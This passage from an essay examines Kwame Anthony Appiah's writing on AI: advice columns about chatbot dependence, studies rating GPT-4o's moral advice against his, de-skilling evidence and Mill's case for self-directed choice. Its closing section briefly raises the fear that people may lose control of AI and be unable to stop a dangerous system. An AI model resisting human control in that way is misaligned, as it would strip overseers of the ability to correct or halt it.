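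Appiah had particular doubts about trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, and philosophers have written a great deal about why. Appiah observed that these cases are emergencies, with little time and few options, and that we may not learn much about the rest of life from our reactions to them. Real situations don't come with a fixed list of options, and the main moral task is often to work out how to describe the situation and whether it calls for a decision at all. He did not want philosophers to give up intuitions, since nobody can think about ethics without relying on some.

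Writing an advice column is more compatible with these views than it may seem. Unlike trolley problems, the letters come from people who have to act, who usually have time to think, and who may have described their situation badly. The teacher saw a choice between hypocrisy and exhaustion, and Appiah asked instead whether the software worked. This kind of redescription fits the book's approach. The harder problem for the column is that he cannot question the others involved and has to rely on an account by someone with a stake in the answer.

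Current Affairs' *The Bourgeois Morality of 'The Ethicist'* (2024) makes a different complaint, that the column is full of dilemmas that only the well-off face and that don't touch structural injustice. That seems unfair when applied to a letter about an unplanned pregnancy. The complaint is stronger when a letter involves structural injustice, as when a reader wondered whether it was wrong to buy a home in a gentrifying neighborhood. Appiah replied that a buyer who behaves like a neighbor rather than an investor might even ease some of the effects that worried her. This helps the buyer, but one buyer's good behavior does little about rents or housing policy. An advice column can hardly avoid this problem, because most people who write to it can change only their own behavior.

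### The partner who asks a chatbot about everything

Later letters about AI came from outside the classroom. In January 2026 *Internazionale* ran a column on whether a screenwriter may use it. On October 15 it published Appiah (2026), *Come posso dire al mio compagno che la sua dipendenza dall'ia sta…* ("How can I tell my partner that his dependence on AI is becoming a problem?"), which answers a woman whose partner had for about a year consulted ChatGPT or Claude before almost every decision. He used chatbots for emails, to negotiate a lease renewal, and even to analyze the couple's arguments. He felt that ChatGPT knew him better than he knew himself. When his career stalled, she gave him advice from her own experience. A few days later he told her that ChatGPT had made some excellent points, which were the same ones she had made.

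Appiah starts his reply by granting that AI is useful and that people already depend on it in spam filters and navigation systems. New tools have always caused de-skilling, in which people lose a skill after a tool takes over the work that exercised it. Socrates was not entirely wrong to fear that writing would weaken memory, though writing also brought benefits. Few people miss knowing how to shoe a horse, but it is worse to lose a capacity that is essential to our moral or intellectual lives, such as judgment, empathy or imagination. Appiah calls this "constitutive" de-skilling, an idea he had set out at length in an essay for *The Atlantic* the year before.

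He explains the danger with a passage from *On Liberty*, where Mill wrote that people who choose their own plan of life must use observation to see, reasoning and judgment to foresee, and discernment to decide. Appiah argues that if a machine does this work, your life in a sense stops belonging to you. He also worries that the man is letting conversations with software replace conversations with her. He calls what happened to her "botsplaining" because she had to hear her own good advice repeated with a machine's authority. He advises her to tell her partner plainly how she feels.

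This case shows how hard it is to give advice after hearing only one side. The man had asked the chatbot about the couple's arguments to understand them better, which could mean he cared about the relationship. Appiah does not discuss that possibility. His advice is still fairly sound, because telling a partner how you feel gives the partner a chance to reply. His diagnosis that the man has handed over his judgment is less certain, because some people talk a decision through with a chatbot and then make up their own minds, and the letter doesn't make clear how often he did.

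The two answers share a principle, although Appiah does not state it as a general rule. A person may give a task to AI if the result is what matters and the AI does it well, but handing it over defeats the purpose when doing the task is how the person develops or exercises a capacity worth having. Grading is mostly the first kind of task, and a 13-year-old's essay is the second. Decisions about one's own life are also the second kind, even if a chatbot would choose better.

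The principle does not settle the many tasks that belong in both groups. An email to a landlord is mainly a means to an end, while a letter of condolence also matters because of who wrote it. It is also not always clear which skills we can safely lose. In 2024 Appiah told the teacher that grading was a skill that needed no more practice. But by the standard of the later column, part of grading is judgment, and a teacher who stopped exercising it might lose something more important than the ability to fold a road map.

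### Comparing the columnist with chatbots

Researchers, meanwhile, had been using the column to test AI. The best-known experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, is by Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, with two colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version. In the first study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, a little higher than those by other members of the public. In the second, GPT-4o wrote advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", and 900 participants rated its advice and Appiah's without knowing beforehand that any of it came from AI.

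Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, though the researchers call the advantage slight. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Participants could often tell which advice came from the AI, so the model did not pass as a human writer. Dillion and colleagues argued that it did pass what they call a comparative Moral Turing Test, which requires only that people rate a machine's moral reasoning at least as highly as a person's.

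GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which the researchers thought might explain part of its advantage. A similar dispute about style followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to the model's writing style.

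Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) raise this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, and avoid it by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the column published after the model's release in March 2023. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its answers would sound like his. Their first raters, in the autumn of 2023, were 17 academics and clergy, 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online. Raters who scored the answers one at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who compared answers side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

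The main experiment had 642 participants and tested whether people would accept such advice if they knew where it came from.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favoring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Reading the answers seems to have reduced people's resistance to AI advice, though perhaps by less than the table suggests, because the first group said which kind of adviser they would prefer, while the others said which answer was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the gap of about seven points between them is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they know that AI wrote it. *A moral Turing test*, a later study, similarly found that participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed came from a human,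 regardless of who had written them.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants favored the AI less once they had read its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these cases were less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended belongings on a beach, and that Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Appiah's column, where he usually gives a definite verdict.

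Christian Terwiesch, one of the three researchers, used to love the column but has stopped reading it since the experiment, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people who read an answer quickly may have trouble accepting one that Appiah reached after long thought. He adds that their average opinion is no more reliable than Appiah's.

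Marcus is right that a rating for correctness measures agreement. A panel of English gentlemen in 1800 would probably have given low marks to advice to refuse a duel, even though the advice was good. People also tend to like answers that are warm and easy to read, but a letter-writer may need to hear something unwelcome. *Experiments in Ethics* gives another reason for caution, because judgments that shift with the wording of a question may also shift with the wording of an answer. None of this shows that Appiah's advice was better. Neither GPT-4o's ratings nor the column's popularity can prove the advice right, so a fair comparison would have to look at the reasons each gives. The experiments do show that by 2023 a chatbot could match a well-known ethicist in ordinary readers' judgment, and the models have improved a great deal since.

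Appiah did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. His answer to the woman with the chatbot-dependent partner is still relevant to the question, because the chatbot's advice in that case was good and matched her own. Appiah was troubled that the man had stopped reasoning for himself, and higher ratings for chatbots would not remove that worry.

The argument seems weaker against advice columns, although people who write to "The Ethicist" are also asking someone else what to do. They ask once, about a problem they could not solve themselves, while the man asked about nearly everything. Most of the column's readers did not write the letter, so they can decide what they would do and then compare their reasons with Appiah's, which exercises their own judgment. A chatbot could help with that too, if people worked out their own answer before asking for its advice.

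## Essays on AI, lost skills and character

Appiah was studying work several years before he wrote at length about AI. According to his curriculum vitae, he directed New York University's "Program on Work: The Hard Problem" in 2018 and 2019. The hard problem was how an economy can produce what people need while its jobs give them an income, companionship and a sense of purpose. If a job provides more than a wage, a machine that improves the product can still leave the workers worse off. In 2021 he published a chapter called "The Philosophy of Work" and gave a Tanner Lecture on professional ethics.

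In "The Age of De-Skilling: Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?" (*The Atlantic*, October 26, 2025), Appiah describes two workplaces where computers replaced workers' skills. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited pulp mills in the American South as computers took over the controls. Operators who used to judge pulp by touch now sat in air-conditioned rooms watching numbers. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but one operator compared it to riding a powerful horse while somebody behind held the reins. The sociologist Richard Sennett studied a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by eye and nose. By the 1990s their successors were tapping icons on a screen, and although the bread was still good, they knew they weren't really bakers.

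There were gains too. The old ovens had burned the bakers' arms, and the heavy trays had strained their backs. The screens also opened the job to a more varied group of men and women, though at lower pay. At one of the mills, an operator told Zuboff that just sitting and thinking had become part of the job.

### Which losses matter

Appiah begins the essay by saying that people used to fear a runaway intelligence that would wipe out humanity, but now that chatbots are familiar, the anxiety has shifted "from apocalypse to atrophy". He accepts that the newer fear has some basis. In one study he cites, of several hundred people in Britain, younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower on a test of critical thinking. That is only a correlation, and weaker critical thinkers may turn to AI more often.

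He then places the fear in a long history of lost skills. Sailors who used sextants lost the older art of reading the stars, and satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary. Music lovers in the nineteenth century played symphonies at home in piano arrangements for four hands. With the gramophone they could hear the whole orchestra, but they no longer knew a piece from having practiced it. In most such cases individuals became less skilled while overall performance improved.

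Bownds (2025), in a blog post also called *The Age of De-Skilling*, praised the essay and reprinted long extracts. The philosopher Martin Lenz, who does not mention Appiah, is more critical of this kind of history. In *Cognitive offloading*, Lenz (2026) warns that we may miss a tipping point if we dismiss worries about AI, as people often do, by pointing out that we coped well with earlier ways of handing over mental work. The warning seems fair, because someone using a sextant or a calculator hands over one task and still decides what to do with the answer. Appiah partly agrees, noting that a language model answers questions and adjusts to the person asking, so that to many people it feels like a stand-in for the mind itself.

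Appiah mainly tries to distinguish the different losses that the word "de-skilling" covers. Some skills disappear with the equipment that needed them, as Morse code did with the telegraph. Others were drudgery, and a neuroscientist he knows is glad to let a language model draft the boilerplate in grant proposals. Accountants moved on to tax strategy when spreadsheets took over the arithmetic. New tools also create skills, such as microscopy. Appiah thinks most de-skilling is benign over the long run.

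Appiah worries about what he calls erosive de-skilling, the slow loss of basic mental or perceptual abilities with nothing gained in return. It is most dangerous when people seldom need an ability but need it badly in an emergency. A pilot who has supervised the autopilot for thousands of hours, for example, might freeze when it fails. He worries more about constitutive de-skilling, the loss of capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, which he later discussed in "The Ethicist". He expects this to lead to shallower conversation, less appetite for ambiguity, and stock phrases where people would once have searched for the right word, rather than to spectacular mistakes.

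Only some people need to keep a reserve skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS, and a few sailors who can use a sextant may be enough for a fleet. But nobody can exercise judgment or empathy on everyone else's behalf. Appiah gives no formula for deciding which skills to keep, but his examples suggest, as a rough test, that some people should keep practicing any skill that will be needed when a machine fails, and that everyone should keep practicing the skills that are part of living their own lives.

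The second half of this test is hard to apply, because the same activity can be a chore for one person and essential to another. The neuroscientist would happily give up writing grant proposals, but Appiah told an interviewer in Il Foglio's *Appiah, the moralist with a passion for crime novels* (2026) that he can only work out what he thinks by trying to write it down. Baking bread was a large part of who the Greek bakers were, even though it isn't one of the capacities that make us human. Appiah explains why in his books, where he argues that people build their lives partly out of labels such as a trade. A general list of human capacities will therefore miss some of the losses that matter most to particular people.

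Appiah ends the essay by saying that the one skill we must not lose is knowing which skills matter. That skill is a form of judgment, so it is also at risk. A pilot who can no longer fly well by hand finds out when the autopilot fails, but people whose judgment has weakened would need good judgment to notice.

### The colonoscopy study

The essay's most striking evidence of de-skilling is a study that Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They examined records from four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were very experienced. The researchers compared how often a colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

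| Period | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI was six percentage points lower after its introduction than before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be small. After introducing AI, the centers randomly assigned patients to a colonoscopy with or without it, based on the examination date. But they could not randomize the comparison between before and after, so something else may have changed. For example, the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or practice would reverse it.

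Appiah weighs this against a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI raised detection rates by roughly 20 percent. He concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the help out of pride, even if they became "fractionally less sharp" without it. He gives the loss in percentage points, which makes it look smaller than the gain. A six-point drop from 28.4% is a relative fall of 21%, so if the 20 percent is also relative, as the wording suggests, the gain and the loss are about the same size.

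A hospital that always uses AI suffers from its doctors' loss of skill only when the system is unavailable, so the loss does not simply cancel out the benefit of AI. But a trial that begins with doctors whose skills are still in practice may overstate what they will achieve with AI once those skills have faded. In the Polish centers, doctors with AI found adenomas less often than they had on their own before it arrived. The Polish study is too limited to overturn the pooled result, and Appiah's advice to use AI still looks right. But the study suggests that hospitals should keep measuring their doctors' unaided skill, because the benefit of AI may depend on it.

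### When the machine works alone

Appiah argues that ability belongs to networks of people as well as to individuals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because botanists and gardeners could. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he relied on results he had not worked through himself. AI is a new part of this network, and Appiah thinks the important comparison is between people who use it and people who do not.

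One of his examples shows that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on the task. People were better than AI at sorting pictures of similar birds, with an accuracy of 81% against 73%, and the two together reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI reached 73% alone and people 55%. Together they reached 69%, because people overruled the AI when it was right. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone also found that working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

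This is a serious difficulty for the essay, because as AI improves, more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews. There is some evidence of this in Appiah's own field. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that peer-reviewed philosophy journals have published AI-written articles and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. In an announcement reproduced in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg, 2026), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, writes that AI systems can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one go. If such papers are only superficially plausible, expert readers still have a role in judging them.

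That reply is less convincing for mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, pointed philosophers to an early report. Wiles relied on other people for some parts of his proof, but Appiah stresses that Wiles could see the whole structure. When AI finds a proof, mathematicians may have to take all of it on trust, as Wiles did with those parts, at least until someone works out why it succeeds. The network then holds more knowledge, even if nobody in it yet understands the new result.

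Appiah hopes that expertise will move from producing work to assessing it. In a 2024 study he cites, programmers using an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time checking it. He also describes lawyers and analysts who fall out of practice after months of approving what a system has drafted. The programmers could eventually fall out of practice too, and checking work well depends on knowing how to do it. He suggests regular drills, like a pilot's sessions in a flight simulator, in which employees have to challenge the machine.

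Drills help people who already have the skill, but they do less for a junior lawyer who has never drafted a contract. The comparison with the navy fails here because the navy can order some sailors to learn the sextant, while a law firm that trains its juniors the slow way pays for it and may then lose them to a competitor. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks who bears the loss when people and institutions stop cultivating real expertise. If ability lies in networks, everyone who relies on the network bears it, and no single firm has enough reason to prevent it.

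Appiah recognizes that people must acquire a skill before they can use AI well, and he finds the evidence on teaching with AI mixed. In a Harvard physics course, students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. He also mentions a study of Turkish high-school students that found no real gains from a tutor bot. In the best-known trial of that kind, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also gave some students an ordinary chatbot. Those students did better in practice sessions, but once the researchers took the chatbot away, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had it. Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, describes a similar finding by MIT researchers about people who wrote essays with a language model, though only 18 participants were in the session that tested this. The design of the tool seems to matter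 a great deal, but a student who wants to finish the homework has little reason to choose a tutor that withholds answers.

### Mill and delegated choices

Appiah's next essay on AI concerns character more than competence. "AI is changing what we can do. Who we become is still our choice" opens *People & Technology*, the June 2026 first issue of Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review. In it, Appiah returns to John Stuart Mill and the idea that people's choices shape them.

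This is probably the essay that Appiah lists in his CV as "What Manner of People: AI, Autonomy, and the Ethics of Human Flourishing", forthcoming in the first issue of *The Futures Review*. The subject matches, and the magazine may have changed its name before publication, though neither title mentions the other. The earlier title echoes Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that it matters not only what people do but also "what manner of men they are that do it".

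Appiah told Il Foglio that that book had greatly inspired his thinking about how to live. In its third chapter, Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice. These powers, like muscles, grow stronger with use. People who do something merely because it is the custom make no choice, so they get no practice, even if the custom is good. Mill then imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks replacing even the imperfect people of his own day with these machines would be a considerable loss.

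The argument applies to AI even when its advice is good. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take, and it recommends the one that suits her better. She gets a good job but misses the work of finding out what she cares about, and after enough such decisions she may be less able to say what that is. Better AI would make the problem worse, because she would have fewer reasons to stop asking it.

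The argument would be too strong if it counted against all advice. Mill thought it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us, but he wanted adults to interpret other people's experience for themselves. On that view, it matters whether she weighs the chatbot's answer or merely adopts it. She could exercise her judgment more by asking it for the strongest objections to the job she prefers. The danger is that adopting the answer takes less effort and may produce an equally good result.

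Other philosophers have raised similar worries for different reasons. Shannon Vallor wrote about "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper, which Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* cites in arguing that a life without choices would be less than human. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* goes beyond Mill's argument about character by considering judges, doctors and citizens who already owe other people a decision. She argues that when they hand that decision to AI, they degrade the dignity of the people it affects as well as their own, even if the AI always agrees with human experts. A defendant could therefore object to a machine's sentence for reasons unrelated to the judge's lack of practice.

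Microsoft, the publisher, has an obvious interest in the subject. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, says the company's goal is AI that amplifies human potential and does not replace it. Microsoft's interest is no reason to reject Appiah's argument, but the words "still our choice" in the title deserve some scrutiny, because an employee whose company requires AI, or whose colleagues all work faster with it, has only a limited choice. Mill feared the pressure of custom as much as the power of the state, so his argument applies to the companies that design and promote these tools as well as to the people who use them.

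### Catastrophic risk, control and regulation

In "The Age of De-Skilling", Appiah mentions human extinction only to describe how public anxiety has changed. He does not estimate its likelihood, argue that the earlier fear was mistaken, or discuss AI systems that might resist human control. When he asks how we can keep authorship of the systems that take over our thinking, he is concerned with preserving human judgment. He does want skilled people to stay accountable for high-stakes decisions and to treat AI output as a hypothesis to test. His practical suggestions are for schools, employers and training academies, and he proposes no new laws.

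The August 2026 *Il Foglio* interview adds little on these questions. In it, Appiah approves of Pope Leo XIV's statements on AI because the Pope wants everyone to understand its economic, social and moral costs as well as its benefits. You On AI's *Kwame Anthony Appiah — On AI* is longer, with ten chapters, including one on honor and shame, but the AI model Opus 4.6 generated it as a simulation of his thought. A note at the front states that Appiah neither wrote nor endorsed it.

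The older fear, that people will lose control of AI, remains. Suleyman describes the advanced AI that Microsoft wants to build as "designed to remain controllable", which suggests that control is not assured. Appiah compares people who supervise automated systems to a lifeguard who spends most days watching good swimmers in calm water and must then act fast when someone is drowning. If people lose the skills they need to check what AI is doing, they will also be less able to stop a dangerous system, a connection between the two fears that Appiah does not explore.
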